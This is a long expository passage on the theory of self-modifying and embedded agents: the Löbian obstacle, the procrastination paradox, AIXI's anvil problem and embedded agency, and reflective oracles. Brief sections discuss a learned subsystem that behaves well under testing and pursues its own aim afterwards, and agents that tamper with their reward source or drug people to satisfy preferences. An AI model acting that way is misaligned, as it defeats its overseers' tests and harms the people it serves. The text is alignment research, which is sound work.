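where $P'(o')$ is the probability that the successor will observe $o'$. The symbol $*$ stands for a breakdown of the boundary, as when a falling crate crushes the computer, and $EU'_*$ is the expected utility in that case.

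Suppose the parcel sorter's successor has a better default, worth 0.7, and a breakdown has a probability of 1% and is worth 0. If the successor always used its default, the change would be worth $0.99 \times 0.7 = 0.693$, which is more than 0.6. The successor will depart from its default only when it has a proof that the alternative is at least as good. The change therefore looks safe, because the sorter should expect at least 0.693.

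To write this argument as a formal proof, the sorter has to get from "the successor has a proof that its action is good enough" to "the action is good enough". Write $\Box\varphi$ for "the successor's system proves $\varphi$". For every statement $\varphi$ of this kind, the sorter needs

$$\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi.$$

People who trust a proof system go from "the system can prove $\varphi$" to "$\varphi$ is true" without noticing the step. The sorter's designers took it when they concluded that the design never does worse than its fallback. The sorter itself cannot take it if the successor uses the same proof system, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Löb's theorem states that a system can prove "if this system can prove $\varphi$, then $\varphi$ is true" only for statements $\varphi$ that it can already prove.

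The proof needs a few rules about provability, which *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) lists. If the system proves a statement, it can prove that the statement is provable. It can also prove this rule about itself. If it proves an implication and its premise, it proves the conclusion, and it knows this as well. Finally, it can express sentences about their own provability. Suppose the system proves $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$, and let $\psi$ be a sentence that means "if $\psi$ is provable, then $\varphi$". The system can then reason as follows:

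1. If $\psi$ is provable, then "if $\psi$ is provable, then $\varphi$" is provable, because the two sentences are equivalent.
2. If $\psi$ is provable, then "$\psi$ is provable" is provable too.
3. Therefore, if $\psi$ is provable, $\varphi$ is provable.
4. By the assumption $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$, if $\psi$ is provable, then $\varphi$ is true.
5. Step 4 is the sentence $\psi$ itself, so the system has just proved $\psi$. It can therefore prove that $\psi$ is provable, and step 4 then yields $\varphi$.

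If $\varphi$ is "0 = 1", a system that proves "if I can prove 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" also proves 0 = 1. So no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. For the parcel sorter, $\varphi$ is "this action is at least as good as the default". If the designers add an axiom of complete self-trust, the sorter can prove that every action is at least as good as the default, even throwing the parcels into a river.

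If they leave out the axiom and use ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, the sorter can't complete the argument and rejects the successor, a problem called the Löbian obstacle.

The sorter could get around this problem by running the successor's program on every possible observation and checking each proof it produces. The sorter accepts valid ZFC proofs, as its successor does, so it wouldn't need a general principle of trust. But it would have to do all the successor's thinking in advance, which defeats the purpose of building a successor that is cleverer or that will think later.

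MIRI's *Robust Delegation* (2018) calls the missing ability Vingean reflection. An agent with this ability can trust its future self to use its intelligence to pursue the same goals, without having to predict exactly what that self will do. A driver who plans a route through an unfamiliar city trusts their future self in this way, because they leave the individual steps for later.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the obstacle a year before Fallenstein and Soares did. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the announcement of their 2013 draft, introduces "tiling" agents, which approve building agents very like themselves, with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. Each agent must prove that creating its successor will achieve a fixed goal. Fallenstein and Soares instead studied the problem for agents that maximise expected utility,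 using a version of Orseau and Ring's model.

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine has the same problem and another one. By default it leaves itself unchanged, and to rewrite itself it must prove that the rewrite is strictly better. Since it can't prove its own proof system consistent, it can't rule out that its unchanged self would accept a faulty proof and happen to take the best possible action. It therefore can't prove that any rewrite is strictly better.

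### The button that nobody presses

Fallenstein and Soares use a simple example to show how giving an agent more trust in itself can go wrong. The agent wants a button to be pressed and doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, it will be in exactly the same situation at the next step, running the same program.

Suppose the agent considers doing nothing now. At the next step, it will either press the button or have found a proof that leaving it for later is fine. If it trusts its own proofs, it concludes that the button will end up pressed in both cases, so doing nothing now is fine. Because every later step is identical, the agent never presses the button. Yudkowsky called this the procrastination paradox.

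In the formal version, pressing is worth 1, the default action is to press, and doing nothing is worth whatever the agent's next choice is worth. The agent needs a proof that doing nothing is worth at least 1. It can inspect its own program and see that its next choice will be either the default, worth 1, or an action with a proof that it is worth at least 1. The axiom of self-trust lets the agent infer from the existence of that proof that the action is in fact worth at least 1, so doing nothing is also worth at least 1.

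Once the agent has settled on doing nothing, however, the definition of its value is circular. It only sets the value of doing nothing equal to itself, so that value need not be 1.

An agent that reasons in ZFC can't in general infer a statement from the fact that ZFC proves it, so the button agent can't justify waiting, and it presses the button. The same limitation stops the parcel sorter from installing a better program. Any remedy therefore has to let the sorter install that program without letting the button agent accept the absurd argument for waiting.

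A commenter on *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* objected that the argument depends on an endless chain of successors. If the chain had a last member, that member would have to press the button, and the earlier ones would be right to rely on it. The commenter doubted that agents could keep leaving the task to their successors forever in real life.

This objection is fair, and the story also fails if waiting lowers the expected value at all. With a 1% risk per step that something destroys the agent, waiting one step is worth 0.99 and pressing now is worth 1. The example still works as a test of a rule of reasoning, because a rule that approves waiting forever can prove false things, and a designer would have little reason to trust it elsewhere. The paradox also returned in almost the same form in a system that Paul Christiano and colleagues built to avoid the Löbian obstacle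 by using probabilities.

### Partial remedies and their prices

Löb's theorem concerns a system that trusts itself, so an agent can avoid the problem by trusting only a weaker system. Fallenstein and Soares take this remedy from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. Let $T_0$ be ZFC, let $T_1$ be $T_0$ plus the axiom that whatever $T_0$ proves is true, and so on. An agent using $T_7$ can approve a successor that uses $T_6$. All these systems are consistent under an assumption that mathematicians already use to prove ZFC consistent.

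This limits the agent to seven rewrites, because each change uses up one level, even if it only corrects a small error. A designer could start at $T_{1000}$ instead, but the levels would still run out, and every version could prove less than its parent.

Fallenstein found a more promising sequence, in which $T_0$ trusts $T_1$, $T_1$ trusts $T_2$, and so on without end. The agent can then rewrite itself any number of times, but it can trust its successor's proofs only of statements that some checkable property holds at every time. "The AI does not destroy the world up to time $t$, for every $t$" is such a statement, because a single bad moment would refute it. The restriction excludes the claim that the procrastinator relies on, "Somebody will eventually press the button," because no amount of waiting could refute it.

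Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Procrastination Paradox*, reports a theorem showing why some restriction is necessary. If every theory in an endless series proves the full soundness of the next, all of them have only nonstandard models. A nonstandard model of arithmetic contains extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary number. In such a model, "somebody presses the button at step $N$" can be true for an $N$ that no clock will ever reach, so the agent's beliefs are consistent but wrong about the world.

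Comparisons of expected utility can also take the limited form if the agent discounts the future, for example by weighting successive steps 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Plan A is then at least as good as plan B exactly when it passes every one of an infinite list of finite checks. For each time, the check is that A's utility up to then, plus the most A could still gain, is at least B's utility up to then.

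Suppose each step earns 1 once the agent has pressed the button. After one step, a plan never to press has earned nothing and can earn at most 1/2 from then on. Pressing immediately earns 3/4 in the first two steps, so the plan never to press fails the check. The method requires utilities and weights that a computer can calculate exactly, but it covers a version of the problem close to Orseau and Ring's.

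Even then, the agent has to prove some facts about its surroundings, mainly that the action installs the successor and that the successor's default is at least as good as the old one. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) showed that an agent can do this in causal graphs (diagrams of which events affect which others) with a particular structure.

Other proposals give up something different. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the second agent think but not act. The first agent then has to approve only particular conclusions, rather than every conclusion the second might reach. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean that some parts of its code can't be changed. The old code that makes the final decisions would stay in place, along with any faults in it, however much the rest improved.

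Hibbard (2014), in *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe*, proposes avoiding infinity in the theory of agents. He cites an estimate that the universe can hold at most $10^{120}$ bits of information and proposes a logic for agents in it that is both consistent and complete. In a finite world, checking every case could in principle settle every question. But an agent that is a small part of that world could never finish checking, so it would still need a quicker way to judge its successor.

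### What changed when agents reasoned with probabilities

Later work moved away from agents that demand proof. An agent can know all the axioms and still be unsure what follows from them, just as a person can know how to calculate $\pi$ without knowing its trillionth digit. Researchers call this logical uncertainty. The main result is logical induction, a method that Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016 for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. In ordinary probability theory, beliefs are rational only if nobody can construct a set of bets that the believer is certain to lose. MIRI explains that logical induction weakens this test by considering only bets that somebody could find by a fairly quick calculation.

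Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he gave no example of an agent that could trust its successors on that basis. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport sketched such agents in *Understanding Trust* (2025). By their definition, an agent trusts its later self if it could modify that self and doesn't prefer to. Their agents follow updateless decision theory, under which an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew its situation.

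One version of the rule chooses a response to every possible observation in a single calculation. Such an agent trivially has no reason to modify itself, because it has no later decisions left to trust. The other version works out each response only when it is needed, which is more realistic but can go wrong. Suppose someone asks the agent twice to press a red or a green button and erases its memory of the first choice. It gets \$10 for green both times, \$5 for red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it thinks its other self will press red with a probability above 2/3, it presses red too, but it would rather rewrite itself so that both selves press green.

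Demski and colleagues assume such cases away, then argue as follows. Suppose the sorter could solder its circuits in the morning so that it must put heavy parcels in bin 4 in the afternoon. This is worth the same as pretending to solder and then choosing bin 4 anyway, which can't beat the best pair of morning and afternoon choices. The sorter believes that its afternoon self will choose the afternoon half of the best pair, so it gains nothing by soldering, even if it doesn't know which bin that will be.

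The assumptions are strong. Each modification can change only one response. The agent also has to know how valuable its later choice will be, which Demski and colleagues compare to knowing how good your next chess move is before you know the move.

They also assume that the world is fair, meaning that outcomes depend on what the agent does and not on how its program works. They point out that an unfair environment could punish an agent for staying the same. Orseau and Ring allow unfair environments, including one that offers the Simpleton Gambit and one that gives a reward of 0 to one particular program. The 2025 theorems therefore don't cover some of the cases that led Orseau and Ring to put the agent's code inside the world.

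Logical induction hasn't fully solved the problem, because its beliefs can be almost arbitrary before it has had time to calculate, and an updateless agent acts on its earliest beliefs. Demski and colleagues conjecture that some further conditions would be enough for a theorem about realistic reasoners, but they haven't proved it. In 2018, MIRI reported that the results applied only to limited decision procedures, such as aiming for an acceptable threshold instead of the maximum. The 2025 sketches cover maximisers, but they rely on those assumptions. An agent that insists on proof in its own system still faces the full obstacle. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* proposes two logics that avoid it, and reports that most standard logics of knowledge and belief in game theory, computer science and philosophy become inconsistent once agents can reason about themselves.

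### Does scoring programs from outside avoid the problem?

As a definition, Orseau and Ring's equation avoids both difficulties. If utility in the button world is 1 at every step after the first press, and the weights add up to one, a program that presses in the first step scores nearly as high as any program can. The procrastinator, which never presses, scores 0. Its argument for waiting doesn't affect its score, because the equation depends on what happens in the world and not on what the program can prove.

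Someone still has to find the winning program. This is less of a problem for the first version, because human designers can approve a suggester-verifier agent by the informal argument above. They already believe that what ZFC proves is true and don't need ZFC to prove it. The obstacle appears when their program has to decide whether to install a second version, because it can't rely on that belief and the designers may no longer be there to decide.

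Orseau and Ring's definition does not require proof, so a program could test its successors instead. The Löbian obstacle is therefore not a flaw in the 2012 equation.

But small risks add up over a long series of rewrites. If each rewrite has a 1% chance of ruining the agent, the agent has about a 37% chance of surviving a hundred of them. To raise that to 99%, the risk per rewrite would have to be about one in ten thousand, and a tester would struggle to establish that for a successor more capable than itself. The equation doesn't specify how a program that improves itself for a long time should judge its successors, so the designer has to work that out.

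## How does MIRI's account of embedded agency compare?

Fallenstein and Soares built on Orseau and Ring's equation, but most of MIRI's writing about agents inside the world grew out of a complaint about AIXI that Yudkowsky called the anvil problem. Suppose engineers could build AIXI, put it in a robot and reward it for scientific discoveries. It does so well that they let it design its own experiments, and it then drops an anvil on its own head to see what happens.

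### Would AIXI drop the anvil?

The argument depends on AIXI giving shorter programs more weight. AIXI has observed something at every step of its life. A program that predicts all those observations and then stops is longer than one that goes on printing, because it needs an instruction to stop. No past observation can rule out the shorter program. If the instruction takes 10 bits, the stopping program gets about a thousandth of the weight. If a life without the experiment is worth 60 and death is worth 0, AIXI drops the anvil as soon as it expects to gain more than about 0.06 from what it learns.

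The program that stops printing at the crash could also be the shorter one. A program that keeps printing after the crash has to specify what it prints, and nothing in the theory guarantees that this takes fewer bits than stopping.

Critics replied in the online comments that the anvil problem had little to do with whether an agent can represent itself. They argued that any agent that learns by trial and error can be ruined in a world where some mistakes are permanent. People avoid cliffs because evolution gave them a fear of heights and a sense that death is bad, and a robot would need similar knowledge from its designers. One AIXI specialist, commenting anonymously, added that trainers could punish the first steps towards a dangerous experiment, as parents do. He thought AIXI might be easier to raise than a teenager, because it explores only as much as it expects to be worthwhile.

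MIRI's side answered that no living person has experienced death, yet people foresee their own deaths by watching others die. AIXI can do part of this because, as Orseau noted, it can foresee damage to a body that is part of its environment. The critics seem to be right about the anvil as long as it hits only the body.

Damage to the computer is a harder case. AIXI*tl*, Hutter's version of AIXI with limits on computing time and program length, might notice that the contents of its memory chips match its own predictions. It would still spend nothing to shield those chips from a cosmic ray, because its formula assumes that the same maximiser will make every later choice. A critic pointed out that AIXI does consider worlds in which the environment stops obeying its output and starts obeying another machine's. But AIXI would have to give those worlds a high weight before the first such change,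 when it has no evidence for them.

Bensinger (2014), in *The Problem with AIXI*, called this fault Cartesianism, after Descartes's separation of mind and body. He had earlier listed three symptoms: AIXI cannot foresee its own end, cares only about its inputs, and does not improve itself. Most of *The Problem with AIXI* is a dialogue between "Rob", who speaks for Bensinger and Yudkowsky, and "Xia", an invented defender of AIXI. Bensinger concluded that Solomonoff's method is the wrong foundation for AI, "not because it's an uncomputable idealization, but because it's Cartesian". Orseau and Ring had made the same comparison with dualism two years earlier.

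### A trade that AIXI cannot make

In 2014 MIRI released a game that illustrates the problem. It is set in Botworld, a simulated grid where each robot carries a small computer that other robots can inspect. One robot, Rob, holds cargo worth \$1, and another, Omega, holds cargo worth \$100. Omega will give up its cargo if Rob commits to giving up its own.

Omega can't simulate Rob, so it reads the first eight registers of Rob's computer. It accepts only one arrangement, a short program that will drop the cargo on the next step and then wait. If the trade goes through, Rob picks up Omega's cargo in the fourth step and takes it home in the fifth.

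A small hard-coded program wins this game every time. AIXI*tl* never wins, however often the game repeats, because it can write to the register that moves Rob but not to the registers that hold its own program. Full AIXI, in a world that could run it, would never win either, for the same reason.

Someone could connect AIXI*tl*'s output to its program registers instead, but after the first step the machine might no longer be AIXI*tl*, and its early experiments would probably leave it with a useless program. One reader proposed saving a backup, letting whatever program AIXI*tl* writes run for one turn, and then restoring the backup. This would let AIXI*tl* rewrite its code safely in many cases, but it still wouldn't know that it could die, and it would have no control over the backup.

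Orseau and Ring's 2011 model needs no such patch, although this is an inference from their formula and not a result in their paper. In that model, every action includes the text of the agent's next program, and the trade is a Simpleton Gambit that ends after one turn. An agent that has learned how Omega behaves can calculate that the commitment program would load the original program again after the trade, and compare \$100 with \$1.

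### Soares's two problems

In 2015 Soares, who wrote the game, described a case in which nobody reads the agent's code. A box holds ten prizes. The agent can take one, or it can do an enormous calculation to crack the box open and take all ten. The box contains a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent gets too hot. Legg and Hutter's measure can't include this box, because the environments it covers receive the agent's actions but not the heat from its thinking.

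In Orseau and Ring's 2012 equation, the heat is one more effect of running the program. If each prize is worth 1, a program that takes a single prize scores 1, and a program that attempts the calculation scores 10 times its chance of staying cool. The program that attempts the calculation is the better one to start with if that chance is above 10%. Heat from computation doesn't affect their 2011 agents, because an outside oracle computes their actions.

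Soares wanted a theory of how an agent should learn about a world that contains it. He listed three questions that such a theory would have to answer:

- Which worlds count? Most computable worlds don't contain the agent's algorithm, and nobody has a good definition of what it means for a world to contain one.
- How should the theory score a prediction? An embedded agent could build better sensors, or change the world to make it easier to predict.
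- How much weight should each world get?

A smaller version of Solomonoff's method doesn't solve the problem. Suppose an agent considers only worlds that a computer can simulate in at most a million steps per turn. To check them all, the agent needs more than a million steps per turn. Simulating the world that contains the agent takes at least as many steps, so the agent gives its own world a probability of zero.

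In a footnote, Soares credits Orseau and Ring with describing the problem that humans face when they build an embedded agent. He objects that their distribution $\rho$ must already contain our beliefs about the world, so the equation does little to explain how to form those beliefs.

The objection is fair to the 2012 equation but not to all of Orseau and Ring's work. Soares hoped that a theory of induction would show how an agent should take its own existence into account when forming beliefs. In the 2012 paper, Orseau and Ring ask which environments would most probably have generated a given intelligent program, but they leave the question open. They go further in the memory paper, where they attempt a closely related problem with a formula for how strongly a memory supports each possible world. Soares does not include the memory paper in his references.

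The other problem concerned goals. An agent rewarded for seeing smiling faces may put a photograph of one in front of its camera. Soares therefore wanted goals about the world itself, such as the amount of diamond in it, measured by the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. To use such a goal, an agent has to identify the atoms in its own model of reality, which may rest on physics its designers did not anticipate.

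Orseau and Ring's utility function can score the whole environment, for example by counting the live cells in the Game of Life. This works because the designer of a Game of Life knows exactly what a cell is. The equation also allows a utility function about diamonds, but it doesn't specify how to write one.

### Emmy and the four problems

In 2018, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI grouped these questions under the name "embedded agency" in a series of online essays that became the paper *Embedded Agency* (2019). They describe two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees through a screen and acts on through a controller. He can hold the whole game in his head and never has to think about himself. Emmy lives in the real world. She has no clear boundary between input and output, is smaller than her world, can study and improve herself, and is made of the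 same material as everything else.

Demski and Garrabrant draw four problems from Emmy's situation. The first, decision theory, is how she can choose when her choice is just another fact about the world. The second, embedded world-models, is how she can understand a world too big to fit in her head. The third, robust delegation, is how she can build or become something smarter that still serves her goals. The fourth, subsystem alignment, is how she can keep her own parts from working against her.

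The table compares each problem with the 2012 equation, in which a designer picks the first program and the environment does everything after that. The comparison is an inference from the two papers. Orseau and Ring wrote six years before the four problems had these names.

| Problem | What the equation expresses | What disappears | What it cannot state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | How well each first program would do, including the effects of copies and of code-readers | Every choice after the first program | What a running program would get if it acted differently |
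| Embedded world-models | A program of limited length in a larger world | The program's beliefs, since $\rho$ belongs to the designer | How a small program should reason about a world it can't hold |
| Robust delegation | Programs that replace one another, all scored by one utility function | The difference between a future self and a new machine, and any doubt about the goal | Why a program should trust its successor |
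| Subsystem alignment | The harm that internal conflict does to the score | The parts | That one part has a different goal from the whole |

### Five dollars or ten?

Decision theory is the hardest test for the equation. In an example from *Embedded Agency*, an agent can take a \$5 note or a \$10 note and cares only about money. If it knows its own program, it may know that it will take the ten. To compare the options, it has to work out what would happen if it took the five, but it gives that event probability zero, so the usual formula for conditional probability divides by zero.

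An agent that reasons by proof can do worse. Suppose a program searches for proofs about what each choice would bring. It takes the \$5 if it can prove that the \$5 brings more than the \$10, and otherwise takes the \$10. Let $S$ be the statement "if the program takes the five it gets \$5, and if it takes the ten it gets \$0". The program's proof system can reason as follows:

1. If $S$ has a proof, the program will find it, given enough time, and take the five.
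2. It then gets \$5, so the first half of $S$ is true.
3. It does not take the ten. In logic, an "if" statement with a false condition is true, so the second half of $S$ is true as well.
4. Therefore, if $S$ has a proof, $S$ is true.

By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove step 4 can prove $S$. The program finds the proof and takes the \$5. More computing time doesn't help, because the proof is valid.

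This difficulty does not arise in Orseau and Ring's work. In their 2011 formulas, an action is an input to the environment, so the environment's response is defined for every action, including those the agent will not take. In the 2012 equation, the designer compares two different programs. If $F$ takes the five and $T$ takes the ten, and each dollar is worth 0.1, then $V(F) = 0.5$ and $V(T) = 1$, so the designer installs $T$.

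Once somebody has installed $F$, the equation has no term for what $F$ would get by taking the ten. After the first program, it contains only $\rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})$, the probability of what happens next. The probability that $F$ takes the ten is zero, so conditioning on that event brings back the division by zero.

A little randomness makes the division possible, but it may give a foolish answer. Suppose a cosmic ray makes $F$ take the ten once in a thousand runs, and a machine damaged this way always breaks down before it can spend the money. The average utility of the runs in which $F$ takes the ten is then 0, so by this measure $F$ is right to take the five, although $T$ would earn twice as much. Demski and Garrabrant give a similar example, in which an agent always turns left because only a damaged version of itself would turn right.

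*Embedded Agency* also considers looking at the problem from outside, where one can try a different agent if the first does badly. It objects that this already divides the universe into an agent and a world with an agent-shaped hole, "which is most of the work". Orseau and Ring's maximum over $\pi_1$ makes this division once, at the start. The designer then has a clear choice, but the program has no way to consider its own choices.

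The outside view handles some cases that are hard for an agent reasoning from the inside. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two robots run the same program, and each can cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and the other robot gets 0. If the world copies the first program into both robots, a cooperating program scores 0.6 and a defecting one 0.2, so the equation favours cooperation. If a stranger's program runs the second robot and doesn't react to the first, defecting always scores more. *Embedded Agency* asks how much control an agent has over something that merely resembles it, and leaves the question open. In the equation, the answer is part of $\rho$, so the designer must already know it.

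*Embedded Agency* also considers random experiments as a way to learn what untried actions would do. An applicant for a security guard job might, on rare occasions, steal at random to find out what happens. An interviewer who can read the applicant's program can't predict a random theft and might not hold it against the applicant, so the experiment makes stealing look profitable. But an applicant who stole regularly wouldn't get the job. The 2012 equation accounts for this because it scores the whole program, including how the interviewer reacts to its text.

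### Beliefs, successors and parts

The equation does not include the program's beliefs, whereas *Embedded Agency* examines how an agent reasons. If none of an agent's hypotheses is true, its beliefs may swing back and forth forever, and its estimates may be arbitrarily bad. Even an agent that knew the exact laws and starting state of its universe might be unable to work out what happens tomorrow.

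Demski and Garrabrant object that AIXI explains reasoning only for an agent much bigger than its world. They don't mind that AIXI is impossible to run, because they compare themselves to a theorist who uses a model to explain something. A faster computer or a better approximation to the 2012 equation would not answer their objection.

The two accounts agree more closely on delegation. Like Fallenstein and Soares, *Embedded Agency* treats a future self as just another part of the environment, and Orseau and Ring's notation uses the same symbol, $\pi_t$, for an unchanged program and for its replacement. Unlike Orseau and Ring, MIRI wants the program to have a reason to trust its successor, and the Löbian obstacle arises from this requirement.

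The equation also assumes that the designer has written the right utility function. *Embedded Agency* spends several pages on what happens when the measure only roughly matches the goal. For example, a basketball coach who picks players by height will usually be disappointed, because height and skill are only loosely correlated. Stronger optimisation can make the mismatch much worse. An exact maximum over every program of $\tilde l$ bits is about as strong as optimisation gets, so a small error in $u$ could matter a great deal. Neither paper draws this last inference.

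One remedy in *Embedded Agency* is a quantilizer, which picks at random from the best few percent of options in a trusted set. Applying it to the 2012 equation would mean picking at random from the top 1% of programs that competent engineers might write. If the designer's scores across all those engineers' programs are wrong by 0.001 on average, the chosen program's score is too high by at most $0.001/0.01 = 0.1$ on average, even if all the errors fall in the top 1%. Choosing the single highest-scoring program does not limit the error in this way. Demski and Garrabrant warn that a quantilizer has no particular reason to build successors that are also quantilizers.

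Subsystem alignment is the problem furthest from Orseau and Ring's work. A house-building agent might create a helper that cares only about stairs, and the helper might fill the house with them. The equation would give that agent a low score but could not identify the helper as the cause. Orseau's later method for telling agents from devices might help, if someone could first separate the helper from the rest of the program.

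Such a helper can also appear by accident when a designer searches a large set of programs. It may behave well while it is being tested and pursue its own aim afterwards. *Embedded Agency* gives a simple version, in which a designer wants a program that never prints 0 but can judge programs only by watching them run. Among programs of length $n$ that eventually print 0, the longest wait for the first 0 is a form of the Busy Beaver function, which grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. Even if all the others printed 0 immediately, the average wait would be about that number divided by $2^n$, which still outgrows every computable function. Orseau and Ring's equation counts the whole future, so a 0 in the millionth year lowers the score, but a designer who has to rely on tests may never see it.

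### Which of the four papers did MIRI cite?

Of the four papers, Soares and *Embedded Agency* cite only *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*. Soares cites it in the footnote about $\rho$. *Embedded Agency* cites it as a way of thinking about agents smaller than their world, just before its objection to the outside designer.

The omission is most noticeable in the passage on wireheading in *Embedded Agency*, where Demski and Garrabrant cite Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value*, which appeared in the same 2011 conference volume as the delusion box. They use it to distinguish two agents, each with a box that issues rewards. One wants a high output from the box and will tamper with it, while the other uses the box to judge each plan before acting and will reject tampering because the box gives that plan a low score.

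Demski and Garrabrant add that anything marked as the true source of value "gets hacked". For example, an agent that tries to satisfy human preferences might give people a drug that makes them want only the drug. The delusion-box paper would have been useful here, since its argument covers goal-seekers and prediction-seekers as well as reward-driven agents. None of the open problems in *Embedded Agency* concerns agents with false memories, the subject of the paper MIRI's authors left out.

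### What prose and equations each leave out

By writing in prose, MIRI could describe problems that no one had yet modeled. Someone working only from Orseau and Ring's 2012 equation would have had little reason to ask whether an agent's parts might disagree, because the equation has no symbol for a part. They would also have had little reason to consider the five-and-ten problem, because the equation never requires a program to evaluate actions it doesn't take.

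But a verbal claim is hard to test, as the argument over AIXI's embodiment shows. It ran through dozens of comments, and able people repeatedly misread one another. One participant couldn't see why AIXI would fail to learn that it had a body. He changed his mind after he described a suitable program in detail and found that nothing inside the simulated machine affected its output wire. He then reread an introduction to AIXI and became unsure again. Another participant had asked for equations for this reason.

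*Embedded Agency* has a related weakness. Demski and Garrabrant claim that the basic concepts of agency are confused, and it is hard to think of an observation that would count against this. They say they are not predicting that future AI systems will fail because they are bad at counterfactuals. Readers can, however, check some of their arguments line by line, such as the proof that leads the program to take \$5.

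Readers can find mistakes in Orseau and Ring's work by checking the mathematics. The memory paper's third theorem, for example, contains a slip that a reader can correct without losing the theorem. The 2012 equation has few such results to check, and it avoids several of MIRI's questions only because they can't be expressed in it. Orseau and Ring, too, had to use prose to ask who the agent is and what it means for it to die. In 2025, eleven years after the dispute over the anvil, Wyeth and Hutter set out to turn the familiar complaints about AIXI into statements they could prove.

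## Do AIXI's guarantees survive when the agent is part of the world?

AIXI has two guarantees that Orseau and Ring's 2012 equation lacks. In any computable environment its predictions converge to the truth, and so does its estimate of how much its own policy will earn. Both depend on the true environment $\mu$ having some weight $w$ above zero in the agent's prior. The mixture $\xi$ then satisfies, for every history $h$,

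$$\xi(h) \ge w\,\mu(h),$$

and theorists say that $\xi$ dominates $\mu$. In a deterministic world, this inequality limits how many mistakes a predictor can make, as it did for the prediction-seeking agent. If $w$ is zero, nothing limits the number of bad predictions.

### The grain of truth problem

AIXI gives weight to every computable environment, but AIXI is not computable, so a world that contains it may not be among its hypotheses. *Reflective Variants of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) gives the example of a game between two AIXIs, which neither player can model accurately. Expanding the set of hypotheses to include such worlds does not obviously help, because a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the environments it considers, so the best agent for the larger set would also fall outside it.

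AIXI is further from being computable than Hutter's description of it as limit-computable suggests. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved that no program can make successive guesses that settle on exact AIXI's choices. A program can do this for a version of AIXI whose expected reward is within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of the best.

Game theorists had met the same difficulty. In 1993, Kalai and Lehrer proved that players in an infinitely repeated game come to play an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain much by changing strategy alone. The proof requires each player's beliefs to give some weight to the strategies the others really use, a condition they called a grain of truth. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that class.

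Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, describe a small class of strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each strategy cooperates until some step $t$, or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. Whatever a player believes about the opponent's $t$, the best response is also in the class. If the class also includes tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response can be outside it.

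### An oracle that answers questions about itself

Two programs that try to predict each other by running each other's code will loop forever. Computability theorists often study such problems with an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no program can settle. An oracle that only determines whether ordinary programs halt would not be enough here, because a program that uses it still could not predict another program that uses it.

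Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, defined an oracle that covers programs with access to the oracle itself. It takes a program $T$ and a threshold $p$, and answers whether $T$ outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$. For programs that always stop and output 0 or 1, the oracle $O$ must obey two rules:

$$P(T = 1) > p \;\Rightarrow\; O(T,p) = 1, \qquad P(T = 1) < p \;\Rightarrow\; O(T,p) = 0.$$

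If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random.

This freedom prevents a contradiction. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether it will output 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability $q$, the program outputs 1 with probability $1-q$.

- If $1-q$ is above 1/2, the oracle must answer yes every time. Then $q = 1$ and the program never outputs 1.
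- If $1-q$ is below 1/2, the oracle must answer no every time. Then $q = 0$ and the program always outputs 1.
- If $1-q$ is exactly 1/2, the oracle may flip a fair coin, and everything is consistent.

With a threshold of 0.7 in place of 1/2, the same reasoning gives $q = 0.3$.

Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.25, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must assign some probability between 0.5 and 0.75 that the program outputs 1, and its answers stay consistent even when other programs query the oracle about this one. This turns every semimeasure into a full probability distribution. It also removes the shortfall in probability that Martin and colleagues interpret as a chance of death, so an agent that uses such an oracle would need an explicit death state to predict its own death.

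An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. It constructs a program that outputs 1 with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[V(\alpha) - V(\beta) + 1\big]$$

and asks whether this is above 1/2. If $\alpha$ is worth 0.8 and $\beta$ is worth 0.6, the probability is 0.6 and the agent takes $\alpha$. If the values are equal, the probability is exactly 1/2 and either answer is fine. Without the oracle, the agent could calculate both values more and more precisely and never confirm that they were equal.

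In matching pennies, let $s$ be the probability that the second player shows heads. The first player wins if the coins match, so heads is worth $s$ and tails is worth $1-s$, and the program outputs 1 with probability $s$. The first player shows heads if $s$ is above 1/2 and tails if it is below. The second player does the reverse. These choices are consistent only if both players show heads half the time, which is the game's Nash equilibrium. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proved that agents built this way always play a Nash equilibrium, although each treats its opponent as an ordinary part of the environment.

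### What the oracle restores

In their AGI conference paper, Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor used reflective oracles to define versions of Solomonoff induction and AIXI whose hypotheses are programs with access to such an oracle. The resulting agent, reflective AIXI, can consider worlds that contain reasoners as powerful as itself.

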